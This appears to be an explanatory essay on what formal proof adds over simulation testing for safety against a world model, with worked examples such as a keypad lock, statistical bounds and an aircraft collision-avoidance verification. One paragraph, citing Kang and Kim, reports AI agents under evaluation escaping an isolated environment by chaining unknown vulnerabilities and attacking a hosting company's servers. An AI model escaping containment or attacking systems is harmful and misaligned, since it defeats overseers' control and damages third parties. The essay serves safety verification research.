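# What Exhaustive Proof Adds over Simulation Testing Against the Same World Model

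## What do a simulation test and a proof each say about a world model?

Some machines are too dangerous to test in the real world, so engineers write a mathematical description of the machine's surroundings, called a world model, and study the machine inside it. They can simulate events in the model thousands or billions of times and count how often they end in harm. They can also prove mathematically that no possible course of events in the model ends in harm, or that harm has at most some small probability. Chip designers were routinely using automated theorem provers to check their designs by 2000, as Tegmark and Omohundro recount in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), and some AI researchers now want to apply the same approach to AI systems that could do serious damage.

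A proof is harder to produce than a simulation run. Both rely on the same world model, so both inherit any errors in it. What can we learn from a proof that we couldn't learn from enough simulation runs?

### The terms

A *world model* describes the possible states of a system's surroundings and how those states change in response to the system's actions. Machine-learning researchers now mostly use the term for a model, usually a learned one, that predicts the results of actions. Yu (2026) uses it this way in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, and warns that good predictions alone do not make such a model safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that can also be formally analyzed. World models can also be written by hand, such as a set of equations for an aircraft's motion.

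The *policy*, whose safety is in question, is the rule, program or neural network that chooses the system's actions. Simulating a policy in a world model produces a *run*, one complete sequence of states and actions that the world model allows under that policy. A *safety specification* defines precisely which runs count as harmful, or sets the maximum allowed probability of harm.

A *simulation test* generates runs from the world model and checks each against the safety specification. A *proof* is a derivation, checkable step by step, that the specification holds for all runs of the world model, or that the probability of harm in the model is at most a stated value. A program called the *proof checker* accepts or rejects a proposed proof. Finding a proof may take years, but checking one takes little computation, and Tegmark and Omohundro base their whole scheme on the fact that the check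 works the same way no matter who or what found the proof.

A method is *sound* if every policy it declares safe is safe in the world model. If the model is wrong, a sound method can still pass a policy that does damage in the real world. Declaring a policy safe after a million clean runs may be reasonable, but it isn't sound, because the next run could cause harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known attempt to combine these pieces for AI is called *guaranteed safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Producing one requires a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which is whatever establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

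Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but whether an output hurts anyone usually depends on what happens afterwards. One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and must reject sequences someone could use to make a pathogen. Stating that specification mathematically requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

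An appendix gives the formal version. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permissible range.

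Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate. An over-approximating model allows more than can really happen, such as a simulated pedestrian doing things that no pedestrian would. A proof about such a model still holds in reality, because whatever is true of all the model's runs is true of the subset that can really occur.

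The verifier can provide a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a full formal proof. The proposal's scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to proofs that a human can read. Ordinary testing ranks low because it can reveal failures but gives no firm figure for how many remain. According to the paper, OpenAI spent months evaluating the model behind ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

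The UK's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, and then changed course. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that frontier AI had improved faster than the programme's designers expected, and that it would work on a broader set of tools instead of building specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified artefacts, and a later update, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the main applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become more guarded. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), relaying an interview he gave to The Guardian, reports his view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time. His doubt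 is about timing, and it leaves open how useful a proof would be to someone who had one.

### A lock with one bad sequence

A toy example shows the difference. A machine has a keypad with four buttons, and it does something terrible after twenty correct presses in a row. Exactly one button is correct at each of the twenty positions, and any mistake resets progress to zero. The world model consists of a progress counter that runs from 0 to 20 and a keypad on which any button may be pressed next. The policy controls which presses reach the mechanism, and at first it lets them all through. The specification is that the counter never reaches 20.

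Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error, call this setup a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents it as the classic case in which blind exploration fails, because the chance that random actions are all correct shrinks exponentially with the length of the lock. The version in which a mistake resets progress to the start appears in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). Both works put a reward at the end of the lock for the learner to find. The chance of reaching the end is calculated the same way here, where the tester is looking for a disaster instead.

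There are 4²⁰ possible sequences of twenty presses, about 1.1 trillion, and exactly one of them does serious harm. Suppose a tester simulates a billion runs of twenty presses each, with every press drawn at random. The chance that any run hits the harmful sequence is about a billion divided by 1.1 trillion, or 0.09%. The luckiest run probably matches the first fifteen or sixteen presses of the harmful sequence before it diverges. The tester will almost certainly record a billion passes and no failures, even though the machine can do serious harm.

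A checker that tracks only progress has far less work to do. The lock's next state depends on its current progress and not on the presses that led there, so the checker can list the progress values it has seen instead of whole sequences. It starts with 0. From 0, the correct button leads to 1, which goes on the list, and the three wrong buttons lead back to 0, which is already there. From 1, the correct button leads to 2. After twenty rounds the checker reaches 20, having visited 21 states and tried 80 button presses (four from each state before the last). If it has also recorded which press led to each new value, it can work backwards to recover the failing sequence. That sequence is a *counterexample*, a single run that violates the safety specification, and anyone can check it by replaying it in the simulator.

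The saving comes entirely from looking inside the lock. If the lock were thirty digits long, the checker would have 31 states to visit instead of 21, while trying every sequence at a million a second would take more than 36,000 years instead of thirteen days. This example is easy for the checker, because realistic world models have vastly more than 21 states. A policy with its own memory multiplies that number, because the checker then has to track the memory as well.

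### Proving that nothing happens

A modified policy still passes on every press, except that it discards a correct press when progress is at 12. The thirteenth correct input therefore never reaches the mechanism.

The same billion simulations are certain to produce no harmful runs with the safe policy, but they also had a 99.91% chance of producing none with the dangerous one. Someone who sees only the number of harmful runs therefore learns almost nothing about which policy is installed.

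The proof takes a few lines. It uses an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out harm. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, describe this as the usual form of a safety proof. For the lock, the invariant is "progress is at most 12".

- It holds at the start, because progress begins at 0.
- It survives every step. Suppose progress is at most 12 and somebody presses a button. A wrong press takes progress to 0. A correct press at 11 or below raises it by one, to 12 at most. A correct press at exactly 12 goes in the bin, and progress stays where it is.
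- It excludes harm, because harm needs progress of 20.

If the property is true at the start and no step can make it false, then by mathematical induction it is true after any number of steps. The policy can therefore be shown safe for runs of any length without simulating any of them. Each condition concerns one state or one step, so a finite argument can cover an unlimited number of runs.

However, the invariant a proof needs is often not the property people care about. For safety, progress must never reach 20. With the new policy that is true of every run, but it fails the second condition because 19 is allowed and one correct press there leads to 20. The proof can't assume that the lock never gets to 19, since that is part of what needs proving. "At most 15" fails in the same way, because a press at 15 can lead to 16. Of the bounds below 20, only 12 works. On the lock, a checker can find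 it by brute search, listing the values from 0 to 12 and stopping when no press leads to a new one. On larger systems, a person usually has to think of the invariant. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, whose users still have to help the automatic prover through complicated passages with hints, including invariants.

### One bad run against any number of good ones

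The lock shows an asymmetry that holds for any specification of the form "this never happens". A program P is safe if running it never produces a violation, whatever the input x and the number of steps s. It is unsafe if a violation occurs for some x and s, so one failing run proves it unsafe. Even a million clean runs settle almost nothing, because each checks only one input for one number of steps.

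Kang and Kim take this as the key to an event of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in an isolated environment broke out of it and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own report, as they relate it, describes the environment as tested and validated. The agents strung together several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. Every passed test had been a true statement about its own case, and the attackers needed only one case that was missing from the list. (A proof might not have saved anyone either, they add, if it had rested on the same mistaken model of the component through which the agents got out.)

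The point is much older than AI agents. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but "never to show their absence", and he got there by way of a piece of hardware. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. That makes 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, a finite number, so why not try them all? At some tens of microseconds each, it would take more than 10,000 years. In its whole working life the circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them. But nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. As long as the circuit remained a black box, Dijkstra concluded, the only thing to do was sample, and sampling might leave whole classes of critical cases untouched. The way out was to take the structure of the mechanism into account. (He didn't pretend that this was pleasant.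 After proving a simple two-line search program correct he admitted that the "pomp and length" of the proof infuriated him.)

Testing every possible input does prove a function correct if the set of inputs is finite, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. The slogan is therefore too strong if taken literally. Kang and Kim would likewise count a check of every state a machine can reach as a proof, because the list of states is known to be complete. A billion random runs of the lock make a much longer list than the checker's thirteen states for the repaired version, but only the checker's list is known to be complete.

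Testing every sequence of a fixed length is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover longer runs. Running all 1.1 trillion twenty-press sequences would prove that no run of twenty presses does harm, but ruling out harm at the hundredth press would take a further argument. The checker provides that argument by establishing that every press from every listed state leads to a state on the list, so no run of any length can leave it.

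Any real computer has finite memory, and a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle somebody could always make such a list. Kang and Kim reply that n runs into the billions, which makes the finite case practically the same as the infinite one. That seems right for listing states one by one. Invariants matter because a proof that uses them doesn't need to list every state. The proof for the lock would be exactly as long if the counter ran to a billion.

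All of this applies to specifications that forbid harm outright. If a specification instead tolerates harm with a probability of, say, one in a million, a single bad run doesn't refute it, so a tester has to estimate the rate of harm.

### What undecidability rules out

No procedure can correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe, so some readers may object that proofs of safety are impossible in general. This limit follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Kang and Kim spell out the connection. They start with a program Q that does harm. For any program M, they construct a new program that simulates M harmlessly and then runs Q if M halts. The new program does harm exactly when M halts, so a procedure that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe could also be used to decide which programs halt.

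The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one about the lock. Similarly, no procedure can decide which mathematical statements are theorems, yet mathematicians still prove theorems. If the world model has finitely many states and the policy has finite memory, the theorem's obstacle doesn't apply, though the model may still be too large to check in practice.

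The objection is still partly right. Some safe programs cannot be proved safe within a given system of axioms, and someone searching for a proof has no general way to tell whether to keep going or give up. Kang and Kim take this as a reason to build a system around its safety proof from the start, rather than build the system first and hope to find a proof later.

Kang and Kim prove that any computable method of proposing test inputs, combined with any computable rule for when to stop, will report "no violation found" on infinitely many unsafe programs. An AI model trained on every exploit ever written would find more failures within its budget, but it would still miss infinitely many unsafe programs. The theorem covers all possible programs, so it doesn't measure how often a good tester goes wrong on the programs people actually write. It does show that, however clever the search, "no violation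 found" doesn't by itself prove a program safe.

### Outcomes without probabilities

In the lock example, the world model allowed any of the four buttons to come next but did not specify how likely each one was. The tester assumed they were equally likely in order to draw random presses for the billion runs.

A world model has *nondeterminism* when it allows several outcomes without assigning them probabilities. This is different from the randomness of a die, which has known odds. In the keypad model, any button may be pressed, and no odds are given. The proof about the repaired lock didn't require odds, because it covered each button in turn and showed that none could push progress past 12. A simulator has to choose a button to generate a run, so the tester has to add a rule for choosing that the model doesn't include.

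The tester's assumption about how likely each press is can decide the result. With the original policy and equal chances, a run of twenty presses does harm once in 1.1 trillion tries. If the person pressing knows the first fifteen digits and guesses the last five, the chance is one in 1,024 per attempt, and at least one of a thousand attempts will more likely than not succeed. The world model permits both cases equally. The 0.09% chance of finding the harm in a billion simulations therefore depended on both the lock and the tester's assumption.

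The standard model in probabilistic verification, the *Markov decision process*, combines nondeterministic choice with probability. At each state something picks one of several options, and that option determines the probabilities for the next state. A rule for making these choices is called a *scheduler*. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) explains that every set of runs has a definite probability once a scheduler is fixed. Before that, "the probability of harm" has no single value. Statistical model checking, a form of simulation testing, estimates a probability by the proportion of simulated runs that satisfy the specification. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) states that this method cannot be applied to a Markov decision process until the nondeterminism is resolved. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of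 Markov Decision Processes* (2014) adds that earlier attempts to get around this used a lot of memory and did not fully solve the problem.

Verification handles the missing probabilities by computing the highest and lowest probability over all schedulers in a given class. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (2017) defines the quantities of interest this way, and describes probability as convenient for simulation but not always adequate. For twenty presses on the original lock, the highest probability of harm is 1, because some scheduler presses exactly the right buttons, and the lowest is 0. The tester's one in 1.1 trillion lies between them, and there is no special reason to treat it as the answer. With the repaired policy, the highest probability is also 0, so the result doesn't depend on who presses the buttons.

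Dalrymple and colleagues rely on this to deal with human behaviour. They concede that an accurate and readable model of it may be unattainable, but a modeller can specify a set of possible human actions and require the verifier to establish safety for each one. The guarantee then doesn't depend on estimates of how often people take each action.

A drawback of proof is that it has to hold for behaviour that may never occur. If the modelled pedestrians can do anything, including sprinting at a moving car from a metre away, no policy that lets the car drive among them will pass. The proof would fail even for a policy that a tester with good traffic data might know is acceptable in practice. It therefore matters which outcomes the modeller admits, and real probabilities are worth using where they are available. The formal definition accommodates both known probabilities and unknown behaviour,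 because its world model returns a set of distributions. The measured failure rate of the brakes can go into the distributions, and the pedestrian's unknown intentions into the set.

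## How many simulation runs would it take to match a proof about rare failures?

A specification often can't require zero harm. No driving policy can prevent every brake failure, for example, so a realistic specification limits how often harm occurs, such as to one run in a million. A proof that covers the whole world model can show that a policy stays within this limit. A tester has to count harmful runs, and with a good policy, there are usually none among the N runs.

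### What N clean runs show

Let p be the probability that a single run ends in harm, and suppose the tester draws the runs independently. Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, so all N are clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is large, a clean batch would be a remarkable stroke of luck. The usual convention is to draw the line at luck of 5%, and to ask how large p would have to be to put a clean batch right on that line:

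(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/N. A thousand clean runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of harm is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

The billion clean runs of the keypad lock show a rate of harm of at most 3 in a billion. That bound was true even of the dangerous policy, which did harm once in 1.1 trillion runs when the presses were random, so the tester is wrong to read it as "never".

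One harmful run raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N. If the tester then repairs the policy, the count of runs restarts at zero because the earlier runs tested the old policy.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% replaces the 3 with 13.8, so it takes less than five times as many runs. By contrast, lowering the ceiling on p by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. The bound never reaches zero, because however large N is, a policy with a small enough nonzero p will nearly always pass every run.

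### What the 95% means

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If p is really above 3/N, a batch of N runs will be free of failures less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that after a clean batch there is a 95% chance that p is below 3/N, because that chance also depends on what kind of policies are tested. If a workshop produces only bad policies, each of which does harm in 2% of runs, and a tester gives each one 200 runs, about one policy in 57 will show no harm. The tester will certify those policies as doing harm in less than 1.5% of runs, and every certificate will be false.

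Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, find this way of expressing confidence "rather contrived" and prefer the Bayesian approach, which starts from the tester's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. They show that, for a tester who starts with no opinion, the probability of surviving a further time t after a time t₀ without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has even odds of surviving the next 1,000, and a policy with a million failure-free runs has about even odds of completing another million without failure.

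They add that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten, unless the tester starts with very strong beliefs. An example from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how little the choice matters. They imagine an autonomous car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The word "probably" is about right, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

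### Estimating a rate

Sometimes harm does turn up, and the tester wants to know p itself to within some margin ε. The standard tool is a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959, better known as the Hoeffding bound after a later generalisation. As *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) sets it out, the chance that the observed share of harmful runs exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(−2Nε²). Doubling this to cover errors in both directions, and requiring the total to be at most δ, gives

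N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With a margin of 0.001 and a 5% chance of error, N comes to about 1.8 million.

But 3,000 clean runs were enough to put p below 0.001. The formula requires 600 times as many because it has to hold for every p, including p near one half, where the number of harmful runs varies most from batch to batch. When harm is rare, that number hardly varies, but the formula doesn't account for this. The number of runs required also grows with the square of the precision, so a margin ten times finer takes a hundred times as many runs.

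| Ceiling or margin | Clean runs needed (3/N) | Runs by the Hoeffding formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.8 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.8 billion billion |

The Hoeffding formula is the wrong tool for rare harm. Clopper and Pearson's older "exact" interval uses the number of failures observed. With no failures, its upper end is about 3.7/N, slightly worse than 3/N because half of the interval's 5% error allowance is for errors in the other direction.

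### One rare harm, worked both ways

In a simple example, a system has a hazard level, a whole number that measures how close it is to disaster. The level starts at 1. At each step it rises by one with probability 0.1 and falls by one with probability 0.9. The run ends safely if the level reaches 0 and in harm if it reaches 11. How likely is a run to end in harm?

The proof uses a function that assigns a value to each level:

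V(k) = 9ᵏ⁻¹¹

At the harmful level, 11, the value is 1, and each level below is worth a ninth of the one above it. Now take any level k from 1 to 10 and work out the average value after one step. With probability 0.1 the value becomes nine times larger, and with probability 0.9 it becomes nine times smaller:

0.1 × 9V(k) + 0.9 × V(k)/9 = 0.9V(k) + 0.1V(k) = V(k)

So a step doesn't change the average of V. Since k stands for any level at which a run is still going, this line covers every step that any run can take. If runs that have ended keep their final value, the average of V over all runs stays at V(1) however many steps the runs take.

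Let h be the probability that a run has caused harm by a given step. Harmful runs each have a value of 1, and the others have a value above 0, so the average over all runs is at least h. That average is V(1), so h is at most V(1) = 9⁻¹⁰, or about 2.9 in 10 billion, no matter how long the runs go on.

This argument adapts the lock's invariant, a property that no step can break, to probabilities by using a quantity whose average no step can raise. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale. A function like V is a *certificate*, meaning that anyone can check it with a line of algebra without knowing how its author found it. The exact probability of harm is about 2.5 in 10 billion. The certificate's bound is slightly higher because runs that end safely at 0 still have a value of 9⁻¹¹, which the argument treats as zero.

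The certificate also covers more than the model it was written for. Suppose the probability of a rise is unknown and may change from step to step, but is never more than 0.1. Any probability below 0.1 makes the average of V fall, so the same bound holds in all of these cases.

Getting the same bound by sampling would take a little over 10 billion runs without a failure (3 divided by 2.9 in 10 billion). Brute force is fine for a toy model of this size, because the runs average only 1.25 steps and a computer that manages a hundred million of them a second would need less than two minutes.

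But a batch of 10 billion runs has only about a 7% chance of containing no harmful ones. The true probability is only slightly below the bound, so the batch will contain between two and three harmful runs on average. A tester who sees any has to show by counting that the rate is 2.5 in 10 billion rather than 2.9. To have even a 50% chance of showing this at 95% confidence, the tester needs roughly 750 billion runs.

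It also matters how the two costs grow. Move the harmful level from 11 to 21 and the proof changes by one number in an exponent, giving a bound of 9⁻²⁰. Plain sampling now needs about 36 billion billion clean runs, which would keep the same computer busy for more than 11,000 years. (Plain sampling is the naive way to do it, and importance sampling, which steers runs towards harm and corrects for the steering, needs far fewer.)

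### When sampling is the better buy

The 3/N bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so three thousand clean runs put the probability of harm below one in a thousand whether the world model has twelve states or a hundred trillion. Once the model is big enough, a method that has to visit every state takes more computation than those runs.

Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2006), in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, compared a numerical and a statistical method on the same models. The numerical method covers the complete model. It stores a number for every state, updates them all by repeated matrix multiplication, and produces a probability whose error is below a limit the user sets in advance. This is exhaustive but not quite a proof, because it uses floating-point arithmetic and produces no derivation for a proof checker to verify. The statistical method simulates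 runs to decide only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. After each run, it compares how likely the results so far would be if the probability were just above the threshold and if it were just below. It stops when the results are sufficiently more likely under one than under the other. The user sets how far from the threshold these two values are, and if the true probability lies between them, either answer is acceptable.

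One of the models was a pair of queues, and the question was whether the probability of both filling up within a time limit was under 0.5. Another was a server that attends to a ring of stations in turn, and the question was whether the probability of it getting back to the first station in time was at least 0.5. On a 500 MHz PC with 700 MB of memory available, the numerical method could handle models of up to about 27 million states before the list of numbers no longer fitted in memory. The statistical method only has to store the current state of the current run, and it never ran out of memory. The charts for the ring of stations extend to around 10¹⁴ states.

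The formulas in the study show why. With a 1% chance of error and a band of 0.005 on either side of the threshold, the test needs only about 230 runs when the true probability is 0, but about 53,000 when it equals the threshold. The numerical method's running time grows with the length of the runs multiplied by the number of transitions in the model, while the statistical method's grows with the length of the runs multiplied by their number. So the statistical method is faster, roughly, when it needs fewer runs than the model has transitions.

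Precision therefore decides which method is faster. For a ring of ten stations, a model with roughly ten thousand states, the two methods took about the same time when the tester asked for error probabilities of one in 10,000 and a band of about 0.00007. At any higher precision, the numerical method was faster. Narrowing the band a hundredfold made the statistical method take about a hundred times longer. The group's slides on an earlier version of the work, Parker, Norman and colleagues' *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, report that an error limit of 10⁻¹⁰ does not noticeably slow the numerical method.

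Thresholds of one half are about as far from rare failure as possible, so the study makes sampling look better than it would for catastrophes. It still represents a lot of everyday engineering fairly. In the earlier version, Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2004) recommended statistical methods as a "first resort" while a system is still a prototype, though people usually saw them as a last resort. That advice seems sound. If the tolerance is one in a thousand and the model is too large for an exhaustive method to load into memory, a few thousand runs may still settle the question in seconds.

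### One failure in a billion hours

Decades ago, aviation engineers faced reliability requirements that would take enormous amounts of testing to verify. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

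Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a requirement like this by testing. Their example system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, so it runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

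Even if testers fix every fault they find, reaching the required reliability can take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because testers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

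The Bayesian calculation reaches the same conclusion. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a system has even odds of running a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand hours. Littlewood and Strigini find that the engineer must more or less believe this before the test begins. A thousand hours without failure can't justify that belief for someone who starts out ignorant of the system's reliability, so nearly all of the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

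### When the hours are simulated

Most of those centuries come from testing in real time, and a simulation can run faster than that. Butler and Finelli noticed that testing can be sped up when inputs are rare. If a system receives only one input a month, and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, checking the one-in-a-billion requirement takes about 16 days. They set this aside because a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so trying one every tenth of a second would save no time.

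A fast simulator can make the required number of runs practical. If it simulates a ten-hour mission in one second, the 3 billion clean missions required by the 3/N bound would take 95 years on one machine, or about three and a half days on 10,000 machines. Running the same missions on 10,000 real copies of the system would take over 340 years. Quoting the 1993 figures to argue that simulation testing is infeasible in general therefore overstates the case.

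Simulation also removes two other difficulties that these authors worried about. Somebody testing real software has to decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it. With a formal safety specification, a program does that. And real test inputs have to resemble the ones the system will meet in use, which is hard to arrange. A simulator draws its runs from the world model's own probabilities, so within the model the resemblance is perfect. (Nondeterminism is the exception, as it was with the keypad.)

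The number of runs needed still grows in proportion to 1/p, however much hardware is used. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that must fail with a probability below 10⁻¹² per hour. At the same simulation speed, the 10,000 machines would need about a year of failure-free runs to support that claim, and they would have to start again after every change to the policy. That speed is also an assumption, since a simulator that produces realistic camera images for a large neural network may run no faster than real time, in which case the earlier estimate of 340 years applies again.

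### Multiplying small numbers

A common way to reduce the number of runs is to combine redundant safety mechanisms and test each one separately. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, no one may ever assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate, redundant mechanisms must provide any further safety required. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 takes only 30,000 clean runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for autonomous cars, which can detect objects with several different sensors. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100,000, and they fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10 billion. A tester can check each detector with 300,000 clean runs and multiply the two failure rates.

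A system's failure probability can depend heavily on whether its programs' errors are independent. Butler and Finelli consider a system in which three separately written programs vote on every output, once a second, and each is wrong once in a million times. If the errors are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they aren't, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. In a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and tested each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent versions would. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others. If one version gets an input wrong, that input is more likely to be hard, so the next version is more likely to get it wrong too.

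In simulation, the tester can run both detectors together and count joint failures without assuming independence. But these are the one-in-10-billion events that the multiplication was meant to avoid counting, so the tester again needs 30 billion clean runs. A proof must also account for joint failures, by going through the ways the world model allows them to happen. If the model contains a fog bank that blinds the camera and the laser scanner together, the proof can't derive a joint failure rate of one in 10 billion. Testing each detector separately for 300,000 clean runs would not reveal the fog bank.

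## What did each method find when both were run on the same aircraft model?

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, ran both methods on a model of a real system that steers drones away from other aircraft. A real design makes for a fairer comparison than a toy example, whose author decides which method will look good. Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe but found collisions instead. They then simulated the same model 300 million times to see what random testing would have found.

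### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories: a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which leaves the drone on its course. The designers worked out the right advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a very large table. The early prototype replaced this table with 45 neural networks that together were a thousand times smaller. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values). Each network is tiny, with six layers of 50 neurons.

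Researchers have tested neural network verification tools on these networks for years. Most of them proved properties of a single decision, for example that the network issues a turn advisory when the other aircraft, the intruder, is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because the turn may come too late or a later advisory may undo it. Bak and Tran wanted a proof about whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the drone's course and the new course affects the next advisory.

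The world model favors the system. The drone knows exactly where the intruder is and obeys every advisory at once. Both aircraft keep a constant speed of up to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder flies straight. Every run starts with the aircraft farther apart than the system's maximum range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles). A run is harmful if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. In level flight, they are always at the same altitude. The model also covers vertical motion, in which the altitude gap closes steadily and the horizontal distance matters only at the moment the gap reaches zero.

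Real intruders manoeuvre and real sensors are noisy, so this model leaves out some of what can happen in flight. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the opposite, an over-approximation, and a proof of safety in this model wouldn't establish safety in real flight. A collision in the model still counts against the system, which should at least cope when intruders don't manoeuvre and sensors are noise-free.

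### Working backwards from a collision

Positions, speeds and headings vary continuously, so nobody can list the states one by one as the checker did for the keypad lock. Bak and Tran got around this by rounding. In their modified system, the aircraft move as before, but the network receives the relative position, the heading and the two speeds only to the nearest cell of a grid. Its behaviour then amounts to a finite table, which a computer can fill in by running the network once per entry. Nobody has to analyse what goes on inside the network, so its size and design don't matter. (The prototype's designers had squeezed a table into networks, and rounding more or less turns the networks back into a table.)

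The search starts from the collisions and works backwards in time:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into cells. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can sit at the origin and fly east. On the first grid there were 4 squares for the drone's position, 11 bands for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the drone's heading. Multiplying by five possible last advisories and by two for level or vertical flight gives 1,267,200 cells.
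2. Take one cell and run the motion backwards for a second. The drone's turn rate c is constant during that second, so its velocity changes according to v̇ₓ = −c·vᵧ and v̇ᵧ = c·vₓ. These equations are linear, which means that multiplying by a single matrix carries the whole cell back at once, and exactly.
3. Run the network on every grid point in the resulting set, once for each advisory that might have come before. Keep the points where the network really does give the advisory assumed in step 2. From the others, the drone would have done something else.
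4. Repeat from the points that remain. If the trail gets back beyond 60,760 feet, it is a complete run from a legitimate start to a near-collision. If no points remain, nothing leads to that cell.

If the trails from all the cells end before reaching a starting state, the rounded system is safe in the model. Any run that ended in a near-collision would end in one of those cells, and each of its earlier states would pass the test in step 3, so the search would have followed it back to its start.

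A trail that does reach a start may be an artefact of the rounding. To check, Bak and Tran simulated the original system, without rounding, from a point in the middle of the starting region. If the aircraft came too close there too, they had a counterexample to the original system's safety. If not, they halved the grid spacings in turn and searched again. They prove that this procedure always ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original one. It cannot prove that the original system is safe.

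### The proof fails, then succeeds on a smaller range

The attempt to prove safety at all speeds failed. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a counterexample in under a minute, regardless of the order in which it checked the cells. The original networks also failed on these counterexamples.

In one case, the drone is flying at 140 feet per second when an intruder approaches at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range and keeps the drone turning, but the drone is too slow, and within a minute the aircraft are 309 feet apart. A longer range might fix that. Another case is more worrying because the aircraft would have missed each other with the system switched off. An intruder is catching up from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the drone is already moving away from its path. The system orders a right turn and maintains it for most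 of a minute, which takes the drone back across the intruder's path, 254 feet from the intruder.

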